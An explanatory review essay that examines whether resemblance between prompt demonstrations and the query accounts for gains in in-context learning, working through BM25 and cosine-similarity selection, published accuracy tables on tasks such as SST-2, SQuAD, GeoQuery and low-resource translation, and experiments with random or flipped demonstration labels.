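# Does similarity between demonstrations and the query explain the gains from in-context learning?

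## What would it mean for similarity to explain the gains?

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, the numbers learned in training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) showed that GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, could translate sentences, answer trivia questions and do three-digit arithmetic this way. In the prompt below, the task is to judge film reviews.

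```
Review: The plot drags and the jokes fall flat.
Verdict: terrible

Review: A warm, funny film with a superb cast.
Verdict: great

Review: I laughed from the first scene to the last.
Verdict:
```

The model continues the text, and the word it writes after the last "Verdict:" counts as its answer. The prompt contains no instruction, so the model has to infer from the two solved reviews that it should judge the film and answer with a single word, either "great" or "terrible".

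Each solved review is a demonstration, which pairs an input (the review) with its output (the verdict). The unsolved review at the end is the query. Its correct output, here "great", is the gold label, which the dataset records but the model is not given. Demonstrations come from a pool of N solved examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N), usually the dataset's training set. A selection method picks k of these pairs for a query x, and the model gives each possible output y a probability that depends on the k pairs and on x. Only the choice of pairs varies, while the model and the query stay the same.

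Zero-shot prompting gives the model the query, usually with an instruction, but no demonstrations. Few-shot prompting adds a handful of demonstrations, and many-shot prompting adds dozens to thousands. Brown and colleagues used "few-shot" more loosely, for the 10 to 100 demonstrations that fitted into GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens (word fragments). They drew these demonstrations at random from the training set, and random selection is still the usual baseline for other methods. *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed the main alternative, nearest-neighbour selection, which takes the k examples in the pool whose inputs are most similar to each query.

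### Measuring likeness

The older way to measure similarity between texts is to count shared words. BM25, a ranking function from search engines, ignores word order and raises a pool input's score for each query word it contains. Rare words add more than common ones, and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. A match also adds less in a long text than in a short one, since a long text is more likely to contain any given word by chance. In the prompt above, the query shares the word "the" with the hostile review and no words with the friendly one. "The" is so common that it adds little to the score, but BM25 would still rank the hostile review as the closer match, whereas most readers would choose the friendly one.

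Embeddings can catch the likeness that word counts miss. An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that a neural network called an encoder computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions, so the usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product (multiply matching coordinates, then add), and the bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result ranges from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for a right angle, to 1 for the same direction. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but this example uses two. Suppose the query has the embedding q = (3, 4), and the pool holds three inputs with embeddings a = (4, 3), b = (6, 8) and c = (4, −3). The vectors q, a and c have length 5,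 and b has length 10.

- cos(q, a) = (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96
- cos(q, b) = (18 + 32) / 50 = 1
- cos(q, c) = (12 − 12) / 25 = 0

With k = 2, nearest-neighbour selection takes b and a and leaves c in the pool. With k = 1 it takes only b, whereas straight-line distance would have picked a, which lies 1.4 units from q while b lies 5 units away. Liu and colleagues used straight-line distance with one of their encoders and cosine similarity with others. The two measures give the same ranking when all the vectors have the same length, but can differ otherwise. Which demonstrations count as "most similar" therefore depends on the encoder and the measure, and when similar demonstrations fail to help, the cause may be the encoder.

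Selection methods usually apply word overlap and cosine similarity only to inputs, because the query's output is what the model has to produce and isn't available for comparison. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues encodes the inputs, ranks them, and attaches the outputs afterwards. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) also ranks training inputs by their similarity to the test input. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) embedded only the question of each mathematics problem, although their demonstrations also contained a worked solution. A demonstration can therefore be very close to the query in embedding space but have an output that doesn't help the model answer it.

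### Three claims that sound alike

*Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the choice of demonstrations as the most critical factor in how well in-context learning works. If that is right, and if resemblance to the query is what makes a choice good, then similarity may explain the gains, but "explain" can mean at least three things here.

- **The total-gain claim.** The total gain is accuracy with demonstrations minus zero-shot accuracy. On this claim, demonstrations help at all because they resemble the query, and unrelated examples of the same task would do little.
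- **The selection-gain claim.** The selection gain is accuracy with chosen demonstrations minus accuracy with the same number of random ones. Here similarity has to account only for what careful choice adds.
- **The causal claim.** Resemblance itself does the work, and not a shared label, topic or format that tends to come with it.

The two gains are linked by simple addition. For nearest-neighbour selection,

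total gain = (random − zero-shot) + (nearest − random),

where each word stands for the accuracy under that condition. The bracket on the right is the selection gain. The bracket on the left is what any demonstrations from the pool would have brought, and if it makes up most of the sum, the total-gain claim is in trouble however useful nearest neighbours may be.

Zero-shot accuracy can be low for reasons that have little to do with ability. Brown and colleagues called the setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, because without an example even a person may not know what form the answer should take. To measure how much this matters, Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, split the total gain on nine classification datasets into three parts. The label space part comes from the model no longer giving answers outside the permitted set. The label format part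 comes from it no longer wording a permitted answer in a way that the scoring script misses. The third part, which they called discrimination, is the number of valid answers that change from wrong to right, minus the number that change from right to wrong, divided by the number of test items.

Long and colleagues found that with five random demonstrations, a large share of the gain came from label space and format on all four of the 2023 models they tested. The contribution from discrimination was erratic and sometimes negative. On three of the four models, a written instruction listing the permitted labels did about as well as random demonstrations. When they used nearest neighbours instead, discrimination rose sharply and the share of valid answers hardly changed. On classification, the total gain and the gain from selection therefore seem to consist of different things. The part from label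 space and format is also probably smaller in newer models that follow instructions better, which would make similarity look more important even if similar demonstrations had the same effect as before.

The random baseline has a different problem, which is that random demonstrations already resemble the query. They come from the same pool as the nearest neighbours, so a random film review is already similar to the query in genre, length and tone. The selection gain measures the value of extra resemblance. Some experiments, including those by Liu and colleagues and Chung and colleagues, instead compare the nearest examples with the farthest. That gap combines the benefit of close examples with any harm from distant ones, and it is a poor guide to what a practitioner would gain by replacing random selection with nearest-neighbour selection.

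The causal claim is the hardest to test, because the demonstrations nearest to a query differ from random ones in more than similarity. The closest matches to a favourable review, for example, are often favourable too, so they put the right label in front of the model. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) says that demonstrations convey the set of labels, the kind of input text and the overall format whether or not their labels are correct. Any of these might vary with similarity, especially in a pool that mixes several kinds of text. Chung and colleagues argue that similarity between questions is often a reliable proxy for similarity between labels on non-reasoning tasks, but only a weak sign that two reasoning problems call for the same procedure. A large performance gap between nearest and random demonstrations therefore cannot show that similarity is the cause. To separate the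 possible causes, an experimenter has to vary similarity while holding the label, topic or format fixed, or vary one of those while holding similarity fixed.

If demonstrations similar to the query reliably have its correct label, nearest-neighbour selection works whether the gains come from the similarity or the label. The explanation matters when similar demonstrations don't have that label, for instance when the query is near the border between two classes or many labels in the pool are wrong. A method that works through the label will fail in these cases, but one that works through similarity might not.

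### The arithmetic on three datasets

*The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Zhao and Huang, 2025) reports accuracies that we can use to check the total-gain and selection-gain claims directly. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, with four demonstrations. In SST-2, the model classifies a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. In SQuAD, it answers a question about a passage. In GeoQuery, it turns a question about geography into an SQL database query. Accuracies are in percent, and gains are in percentage points.

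| Dataset | Zero-shot | Random | Nearest | Random − zero-shot | Selection gain | Total gain (nearest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 87.50 | 91.31 | 94.13 | +3.81 | +2.82 | +6.63 |
| SQuAD | 42.30 | 75.95 | 73.51 | +33.65 | −2.44 | +31.21 |
| GeoQuery | not reported | 12.50 | 62.79 | unknown | +50.29 | unknown |

On SST-2 both claims are partly right. Nearest neighbours score 2.82 points higher than random demonstrations, which is 43% of the total gain (2.82 / 6.63). The other 57% comes from having any four reviews in the prompt. This split depends heavily on how badly the model does without demonstrations. Gemma-2-9B, in the same comparison, starts from 67.50 on SST-2 and reaches 93.33 with random demonstrations and 94.47 with nearest neighbours, so choosing nearest neighbours over random demonstrations accounts for only 4% of its total gain.

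The SQuAD results contradict both claims. Four demonstrations raise accuracy by more than 30 points, one of the larger total gains in the study, but the nearest demonstrations do slightly worse than random ones, so similarity cannot explain the gain. The scoring explains most of it. Xiao and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it matches a reference answer exactly, so a model that replies with a full sentence where the reference has two words gets no credit. A single random demonstration raises accuracy from 42.30 to 68.64, which is 78% of the gain from four random ones. The 2.44-point gap between nearest and random demonstrations is less certain than the large gain. With 1,000 test questions, the sampling error on an accuracy near 75% is about 1.4 points, but the nearest demonstrations also do worse than random ones with Gemma-2-9B and with Mistral-7B, the third model in the main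 comparison.

GeoQuery is close to the opposite case. The model scores 12.50 with random demonstrations and 62.79 with nearest neighbours, a selection gain of just over 50 points, which is too large to be sampling error on 280 test questions. Xiao and colleagues omit the zero-shot figure because, they say, the model has no prior knowledge of the dataset. Without that figure, nobody can calculate the total gain exactly, but accuracy with one random demonstration is just 2.61, so zero-shot accuracy is very probably between 0 and 2.61. The total gain would then be about 60 to 63 points, and the selection gain would make up 80 to 84% of it, so the total-gain claim is nearly right for this task.

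So the answer differs across the three cases, even with the same model, number of demonstrations and encoder. The gains may also differ in size for the strongest models of 2026, which Xiao and colleagues did not test. The table would be different for a model that has little left to gain on SST-2, or one that gives short answers to SQuAD questions without demonstrations.

The causal claim remains open even on GeoQuery, where the case for similarity looks strongest. The prompts in that experiment contain questions and finished SQL queries but no description of the database, so the model can learn the table and column names only from the demonstrations. Scoring again requires an exact match, so a query written in a different style can fail even if it would return the right rows. If the question is about rivers in Texas, a demonstration about rivers in Ohio supplies the table name, the column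 names and the expected query style. Four random demonstrations may well supply none of the names that the query needs. The 50-point gain could therefore come from similarity itself or from having the right names in the prompt.

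## How much better are similar demonstrations than random ones?

The belief that demonstrations should resemble the query took shape in 2020 and 2021, soon after GPT-3 made in-context learning widely known. In *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) applied an early version of this idea to a related technique, in which they added demonstrations to the prompt while also updating the model's weights through fine-tuning. They used RoBERTa-large, a far smaller model than GPT-3, and 16 labelled training examples per class. They thought the model might ignore the demonstrations or become confused if they were all very different from the query. For each query, they ranked the training examples within each class by cosine similarity and drew one demonstration per class from the more similar half.

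Similar demonstrations helped on some tasks. On MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same, the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was 74.5 without demonstrations, 70.9 with random ones and 77.8 with similar ones. On SST-2 film reviews, the score was between 92.3 and 92.7 in all three settings. Since every prompt contained one demonstration of each class, the similar ones couldn't have helped by making the right label more frequent in the prompt. But the model was fine-tuned on such prompts, so the result may not hold for a model whose weights stay fixed.

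Liu and colleagues dropped the fine-tuning. They had noticed that GPT-3's accuracy on SST-2 ranged from 86.9 to 95.8 across five random sets of demonstrations, and they wanted a rule that would reliably find a good set. For a query x and a pool of N solved examples, nearest-neighbour selection works as follows:

1. Encode the query as a vector v.
2. Encode each pool input xᵢ as a vector vᵢ. This step needs to run only once for the whole pool.
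3. Score each pool example by its closeness to the query, either as −‖v − vᵢ‖ (the negative of the straight-line distance) or as cos(v, vᵢ).
4. Take the k examples with the highest scores.
5. Join each of these inputs to its output and put the pairs in a row, most similar first.
6. Add the query at the end and let the model continue the text.

The order in step 5 made little difference. On one question-answering dataset, reversing it raised the score from 41.6 to 42.8, and three random orders gave 42.0 to 42.5.

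### What GPT-3 gained

The table below gives the main results of Liu and colleagues. The ± figures are standard deviations over five random draws. The "RoBERTa" column uses that encoder as released. The columns to its right use versions trained further, first on NLI datasets, which label whether one sentence follows from another, and then also on STS-B, which rates how close two sentences are in meaning.

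| Dataset and measure | k | Random | Nearest, RoBERTa | Nearest, + NLI | Nearest, + NLI + STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, accuracy | 3 | 87.95 ± 2.74 | 91.99 | 90.40 | 90.20 |
| ToTTo, BLEU | 2 | 28.4 ± 2.1 | 40.3 | 39.1 | 38.1 |
| ToTTo, PARENT | 2 | 39.3 ± 2.6 | 49.7 | 48.5 | 47.2 |
| Natural Questions, exact match | 64 | 28.6 ± 0.3 | 40.0 | 40.8 | 41.6 |
| Web Questions, exact match | 64 | 41.0 ± 0.5 | 47.7 | 50.6 | 50.2 |
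| TriviaQA, exact match | 10 | 59.2 ± 0.4 | 57.5 | 60.9 | 62.4 |

IMDB consists of film reviews, and the demonstrations for it came from SST-2. In ToTTo, the model writes a sentence describing highlighted cells of a Wikipedia table. BLEU measures how many word sequences that sentence shares with a reference, and PARENT also compares it with the table. The other three datasets contain factual questions that GPT-3 had to answer without a passage to read.

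Nearest neighbours did better than random demonstrations in every comparison except TriviaQA with the original encoder. On IMDB, the gain of 4 points is about one and a half times the standard deviation of the random runs, so a lucky random set could match it. The gain on Natural Questions is more certain, because it is at least 11 points and the random runs hardly vary.

In the abstract of the 2021 preprint, Liu and colleagues give these gains as 41.9% on ToTTo and 45.5% on Natural Questions, which are both relative increases. The ToTTo score rose by 11.9 BLEU points from 28.4. The Natural Questions score rose by 13.0 points from 28.6, so GPT-3 still answered fewer than half the questions correctly. In the published 2022 version, they changed the ToTTo figure to 44.3% and kept the Natural Questions figure.

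Some of the retrieved demonstrations nearly contained the answer. One test question was which garden served as the model for the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan. The pool held almost the same question, with the answer "The Persian style of architecture". GPT-3's answer was "The Persian gardens" with the retrieved demonstrations and "Shalimar gardens" with random ones. Other retrieved demonstrations showed how to interpret the question. For a question about where the Dewey decimal system came from, the nearest demonstrations were about where other things came from, and two of the three gave a person as the answer. GPT-3's answer was Melvil Dewey with these demonstrations and the Library of Congress with random ones. Supplying a fact and showing how to interpret a question count equally towards the selection gain.

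### Nearest against farthest

Liu and colleagues arrived at their method through a pilot experiment on 100 Natural Questions items. GPT-3 scored 46.0 with the 10 closest pool examples as demonstrations and 31.0 with the 10 farthest. This 15-point gap may include harm from the distant examples as well as benefit from the close ones, and the pilot had no random condition to separate the two. If random demonstrations had also scored 46, choosing nearest neighbours would gain nothing over random selection. Each score also has a sampling error of nearly 5 points. The main experiment suggests that much of the gap was benefit, since nearest neighbours beat random demonstrations by 11.4 points there with the same encoder, although with 64 demonstrations instead of 10.

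Margatina, Schick and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, made the same comparison on a much larger scale. They tested 15 models with up to 30 billion parameters on 15 classification and 9 multiple-choice tasks, with 16 demonstrations per prompt. Besides random and nearest-neighbour selection, they tried a diversity rule, which sorts the pool into 16 clusters and takes one example from each, and an uncertainty rule, which takes the inputs that the model predicts least well. Nearest neighbours came first, by a wide margin on classification and a smaller one on multiple choice. Diversity usually came second and uncertainty last. With similar demonstrations, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters scored higher on average across the classification tasks than GPT-NeoX with 20 billion parameters did with random ones.

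Margatina and colleagues then tested the 16 examples least similar to the query. Scores dropped sharply, especially on classification, and they concluded that similarity is vital to successful in-context learning. This test can't establish that by itself, for the reason given above. Their comparison with random selection is better evidence. Nearest neighbours clearly beat random examples, so at least part of the gap between the most and least similar examples exists because similar ones help. Part of it probably also exists because the least similar ones hurt. Selecting by uncertainty did worse than random selection, which shows that unusual demonstrations can lower scores, and the examples least similar to a query may often be unusual too.

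The ranking also depends on the measure. Margatina and colleagues used F1, which scores a model lower than accuracy does if it keeps predicting the most common class. When they scored three of the models by accuracy, diversity came first and nearest neighbours second, still ahead of random selection. If the pool has no labels yet, the diversity rule also requires less labelling. It needs labels for only 16 examples, whereas nearest-neighbour selection uses different demonstrations for each query, so nearly any example in the pool may need a label.

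With a newer model, the three conditions ranked differently, and similar demonstrations did worst. *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on telling subjective sentences from objective ones. The model's F1 score, averaged over the two classes, was 0.76 with random demonstrations, 0.75 with dissimilar ones and 0.70 with similar ones. Dissimilar demonstrations did about as well as random ones, so their 0.05 lead over similar ones reflects harm from similarity rather than a benefit from dissimilarity. With similar demonstrations, nearly half of the sentences that the model called subjective were objective, compared with 31% with random ones. Of the other models tested, one scored 0.73 with random and 0.70 with similar demonstrations, and another scored 0.71 with both.

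### Six algorithms on Llama 3

Shu and Du (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of Demonstration Selection Algorithms for LLM In-Context Learning*, tested six selection algorithms on Llama 3 8B, using five datasets and 4, 8, 10 or 20 demonstrations. Plain nearest-neighbour selection beat random selection in all 20 comparisons, though they stressed that some of the other algorithms often did not. Averaged over the four demonstration counts, nearest-neighbour selection added 2.9 points on SST-2, 3.6 on MRPC, about 5 on SWAG (choosing the likeliest continuation of a scene), 7.5 on CommonsenseQA and 24.5 on QNLI (deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question). The QNLI gain is so large because the model scored only 47 to 52% with random demonstrations, no better than guessing on a yes-or-no task.

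The algorithms that scored below random selection were based on ideas other than similarity. Two variants based on *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* scored between 34 and 45% on MRPC, where random selection scored between 59 and 63%. A concept-based method, which selects the demonstrations from which a small model can best infer the task, reached 93.9% on SST-2 with 8 demonstrations but only 73.2% with 20, compared with 91.7% for random selection.

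These failures are hard to attribute to the choice of demonstrations, because the algorithms also used different code to get answers from the model. The concept-based method and the two *Rethinking* variants shared one codebase, and another algorithm restricted the model to permitted answers. Nearest-neighbour and random selection both ran in the OpenICL toolkit, so the comparison between them is safer, but both scored poorly. On MRPC, nearest neighbours reached about 65%, roughly the score of a model that always answers "same meaning". On CommonsenseQA they reached at most 37.6%, while another of the six algorithms got as high as 66.2% from the same model. With scores this low, a better prompt might change the measured gain of nearest-neighbour over random selection.

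Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, also found that carefully chosen examples scored below random samples. They chose examples that had performed well across many orderings, which made the prompts less sensitive to order and to the number of examples.

### Translation and software

Translation is one of the most studied tasks for demonstration selection, and the early results conflict. *In-context Examples Selection for Machine Translation* (Agrawal, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) used XGLM, a multilingual model with 7.5 billion weights, to translate between English and German and between English and Russian. The average BLEU score was 27.95 with 16 random demonstrations and 29.68 with 16 chosen by BM25. Re-ranking the BM25 matches so that together they covered more of the query's words raised the score to 30.10. With only one demonstration, the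 top BM25 match scored 22.76, well below the 27.75 from a fixed example that had worked well on other sentences.

*Prompting PaLM for Translation* (Vilar, Freitag and colleagues, 2022) found that choosing demonstrations similar to the query gave no consistent gain over choosing them at random. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, translated between English and German, Chinese and French, using five demonstrations from a huge pool of web text. The median random run beat nearest-neighbour selection in all six directions, by 0.4 to 1.5 points of BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality. The average over random runs is less favourable to random selection. From English to German it is 71.8, compared with 73.0 for nearest neighbours and 73.7 for the median random run, so at least one random draw must have scored well below the median.

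For German, the choice of pool mattered more than the selection method. When Vilar and colleagues switched to a small pool of better translations, random selection rose to 74.8 into German and 75.9 into English, and nearest neighbours scored 74.8 and 75.8. They concluded that the quality of the examples is the most important factor. They also suggested that relying on BLEU may have led Agrawal and colleagues to a different result. This explanation is unconvincing because random selection beat nearest neighbours on BLEU as well in Vilar and colleagues' own experiments.

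A more likely explanation is how well the model already knows the language. In *In-Context Example Selection via Similarity Search Improves Low-Resource Machine Translation*, Zebaze, Sagot and Bawden (2024) translated from English into four languages with several open models. The table shows scores with 10 random demonstrations, then with the 10 most similar to the query according to SONAR, a multilingual encoder. The scores come from a version of COMET, another learned metric, that gives zero to any output in the wrong language.

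| Model | French | German | Swahili | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 88.0 → 88.1 | 87.3 → 87.6 | 79.8 → 80.7 | 40.5 → 48.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.6 → 87.0 | 85.5 → 85.9 | 33.8 → 43.5 | 36.0 → 46.1 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 86.0 → 86.3 | 85.0 → 85.4 | 35.8 → 45.5 | 36.5 → 46.7 |
| BLOOM 7B | 86.6 → 86.6 | 57.7 → 60.8 | 66.0 → 69.6 | 46.4 → 51.6 |

Similar demonstrations add almost nothing where the model already translates well. In Swahili, they add 0.9 points for Gemma, which is good at the language, and 9.7 for Mistral, which is bad at it. In German, only BLOOM gains more than half a point, and it is the one model of the four whose training data did not officially include German. Better translation explains only part of the large gains. Zebaze and colleagues found that similar demonstrations also made the models more likely to write in Wolof rather than in another language, which scores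 zero.

The pattern holds in part for a more recent model. *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (Lu, Jhajj et al., 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in 2025, on translation from English into ten low-resource languages. With five demonstrations, BM25 averaged 36.7 and random selection 34.4 on chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation in short sequences of characters and words. Mauritian Creole, the language with the highest random score (58.3), gained only 0.3 points, while Oro, a Nigerian language with a random score of 23.3, gained 5.3. With 1,000 demonstrations, the average advantage shrank to 0.1 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the newest model in these comparisons, none of which includes the strongest models of 2026.

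For code, the clearest case is still GeoQuery, where using nearest neighbours as demonstrations raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at writing SQL queries by 50 points. Similarity seems less useful when the model judges software documents instead of writing code. *TraceLLM* (Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine, 2026) tested whether eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could tell if a software requirement was linked to a given design element or test case. Among the selection strategies tested, the paper singled out one that took account of labels and sought diverse examples. Similarity may matter less here because the task needs only a yes or no answer, whereas an SQL query needs specific names that a similar demonstration can supply.

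### The encoder and the pool

The choice of encoder can decide whether similar demonstrations help or hurt. On TriviaQA, nearest neighbours scored 1.7 points below random selection with the original RoBERTa, but 3.2 points above it with a RoBERTa further trained on NLI and STS-B. Gao and colleagues found a similar result on TREC, where the model sorts questions by type. Random demonstrations scored 85.6, similar ones chosen with RoBERTa scored 83.4, and similar ones chosen with SBERT, an encoder trained to compare sentences, scored 87.5.

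On IMDB, however, the same NLI and STS-B training lowered accuracy from 91.99 to 90.20. An encoder that Liu and colleagues had trained on the sentiment labels of SST-2 did best, with 93.43. That encoder learned to separate positive reviews from negative ones, so the nearest neighbours it finds probably share the query's label more often, which may explain the extra accuracy.

In translation, how similarity is measured mostly affects the size of the gain. When LLaMA-2 7B translated into Swahili with 10 demonstrations, random selection scored 35.8, RoBERTa 39.7, BM25 42.6 and SONAR 45.5. Zebaze and colleagues point out that RoBERTa was not trained to give similar sentences similar vectors. But word matching can do worse than random selection. In *Going Beyond Word Matching* (2024), a method that compares sentence structure beat random selection by 1.58 points from German to English and BM25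 by 3.53, so BM25 scored almost 2 points below random.

Nearest-neighbour selection is limited by how similar the closest examples in the pool are to the query. When Liu and colleagues increased the Natural Questions pool from 1,000 to 70,000 examples, scores with nearest neighbours rose, while scores with random demonstrations barely changed. On ToTTo, the gain over random demonstrations was 16.6 BLEU points for tables that shared column headers with the pool and 7.3 for tables that shared none.

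Agrawal and colleagues found that the gain from retrieval varied even more between subject areas. In legal texts, which repeat many phrases, one retrieved and re-ranked example scored 55.46 BLEU, compared with 32.10 for one fixed example chosen for its general usefulness. In translations of the Koran, the retrieved example scored 13.76 and the fixed one 14.68.

Zebaze and colleagues built eight pools for translation into Swahili, starting with 10 professionally translated sentences and growing to 997. The advantage of similar demonstrations over random ones grew steadily with the size of the pool. It had to start small because, with 10 demonstrations per prompt, every method uses all the examples in a pool of 10. A larger pool may also contain worse examples. When the researchers added between 1,000 and 20,000 lower-quality sentence pairs, all methods did worse. Random selection declined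 most and SONAR least, partly because SONAR kept choosing many of the professional translations.

Vilar and colleagues observed the opposite in their web pool, where noise harmed nearest-neighbour selection more than random selection. Some sentences in the pool were paired with the translation of a different sentence. If one of a query's nearest neighbours had this fault, the others often did too, perhaps because such errors cluster in particular documents. In one case, all the retrieved pairs were on the right topic but mismatched, and PaLM hallucinated a translation. Five pairs drawn independently at random are much less likely to all be bad. Both findings could hold if the effect depends on the type of noise. An encoder that uses only the source sentence may avoid garbled sentences, but it can't detect a clean sentence paired with the wrong translation.

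## Do the demonstrations have to be correct?

Random demonstrations supply much of the total gain on many tasks, so something other than close resemblance to the query must also contribute. The main rival explanation is that a language model can already do the task from its training, and demonstrations mostly show it which task to do. If so, any two reviews in the film-review prompt from the introduction would show the kind of input, the possible answers and the format, however little they resembled the query. This explanation also predicts that the verdicts would not have to be correct, which is easy to test.

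### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues tested whether demonstrations have to be correct, using 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Their six models ranged in size from GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights, to GPT-3. One, MetaICL, was GPT-2 Large with extra training in doing tasks from demonstrations. Each model answered in two ways. The direct method picks the label y that is most probable given the query x, P(y | x). The channel method picks the label that makes the query's text most probable, P(x | y). In both methods, the demonstrations come first in the prompt.

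Min and colleagues put 16 demonstrations, drawn at random from the training set, in every prompt. They kept the inputs but replaced each gold label with a random one from the permitted set. Scores fell by 0 to 5 points on nearly all the models, and the average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Some of this loss came from a change in how often each label appeared. When the random labels had the same frequencies as the labels in the training set, the loss for GPT-J (6 billion weights) with the channel method shrank from 5.0 points to 3.5.

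In a two-class task, a random label is still right half the time, so Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. MetaICL kept 92% of its total gain on classification and all of it on multiple choice. GPT-J kept 97% on multiple choice and lost nearly 10 points on classification, where it still did better than with no demonstrations.

They then changed other features of the demonstrations, with the labels still random:

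- **Kind of input.** Replacing the inputs with random news sentences of similar length cost 3 to 16 points, except for MetaICL with the direct method.
- **Set of answers.** Replacing the labels with random English words cost 5 to 16 points with the direct method. With the channel method, which does not have to produce a label, it cost 0 to 2.
- **Format.** A list of inputs without labels, or of labels without inputs, did about as well as no demonstrations or worse.

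MetaICL with the direct method kept 95% of its total gain on classification when the prompt paired random news sentences with random permitted labels, the largest share kept under any of these changes to the inputs, labels and format. The news sentences had nothing to do with the query, so resemblance to it could account for at most 5% of that gain. With the channel method, real inputs paired with random English words kept 75 to 87% of the gain. The 95% result does not hold for models in general. On multiple choice, GPT-J with the direct method did worse with news sentences than with no demonstrations at all. Min and colleagues suggest that MetaICL's extra training taught it to rely on simple features such as the format.

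Min and colleagues drew the demonstrations in their main experiment at random, so they tested wrong labels only on inputs that loosely resemble the query. Later work found that correct labels matter more when the inputs closely match the query. Min and colleagues also tried an extreme case in which every demonstration paired the query itself with a random label. This did much worse than most other kinds of demonstration. They think the model treated the repeated text as part of the separator between examples rather than as an input, so the result is probably weak evidence about ordinary nearest neighbours.

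### Where wrong labels cost more

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, argued that averages over many datasets had hidden large effects. They varied the share s of demonstrations with correct labels and fitted a straight line to the results:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁s

The slope β₁, called the sensitivity, averaged 0.309 over 17 classification datasets in the study's own setup, so changing all the labels from correct to wrong would lower accuracy by about 31 points. On individual datasets it ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. The table shows accuracy on SST-2 film reviews with 16 demonstrations, averaged over five runs.

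| Model | Zero-shot | All correct | 75% correct | 50% correct | 25% correct | All wrong | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 75.5 | 90.3 | 75.8 | 59.4 | 61.7 | 49.4 | 53.6 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 74.5 | 88.3 | 78.4 | 70.8 | 70.9 | 70.7 | 84.9 |

For GPT-J, demonstrations with random labels were worse than none, so its entire gain on this dataset depended on the labels. GPT-NeoX seems to have kept most of its gain with random labels, but that figure is unreliable. With two classes, random labels are about 50% correct, so the random-label and 50%-correct columns should nearly match. For GPT-NeoX they differ by 14 points, and each has a standard deviation above 10. Five runs are too few to tell how much of its gain it kept.

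The highest sensitivity, 0.815, is also misleading as a measure of what the model learns from correct pairs. It comes from a hate-speech dataset in which nearly 90% of the texts have the same label, so making every label wrong removes most instances of that label from the prompt. Accuracy fell to 13 or 14%. When Yoo and colleagues instead shuffled the labels among the demonstrations, which breaks the pairing but keeps the label frequencies, GPT-NeoX scored 89.5%, compared with 85.0% with correct labels. They recognized this problem and repeated the test on the unbalanced datasets with equal numbers of each label. The average sensitivity was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for GPT-NeoX, so the pairing does matter, but less than a sensitivity of 0.815 would imply.

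Several differences in method help explain why the two papers disagree. Yoo and colleagues mainly used the direct method, and they found that the channel method made models less sensitive to wrong labels. Describing the task in more detail in the prompt also reduced sensitivity without lowering accuracy, which fits the rival account, because the labels then add less information. Sensitivity was also low where the model could barely do the task, since wrong labels had little accuracy to reduce. This affects the earlier result too, because Min and colleagues report that three of their models, used with the direct method, were no better than guessing on many classification datasets.

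### Larger and newer models

Jerry Wei and colleagues tested larger models, including PaLM, in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023). They used 16 demonstrations per class and flipped a growing share of the labels, for example by swapping "positive" and "negative", but left the query labels unchanged. A model unaffected by the demonstrated labels would keep its accuracy, while a 90% accurate model that always predicts the flipped labels would drop to 10%. When all labels were flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, averaged over six datasets, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly predicted the flipped labels. The accuracy of small models hardly changed, and that of the original GPT-3 fell only to about chance.

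Instruction training also made a difference. PaLM fell as low as 31%, but Flan-PaLM, the same model with further training on tasks phrased as instructions, never fell clearly below 50%. Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", so that the models could only learn from how inputs and labels were paired. Large models lost little accuracy and small ones lost a lot. Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM on this test. Instruction training seems to help a model learn new pairings, but it increases the model's reliance on the ordinary meaning of labels even more.

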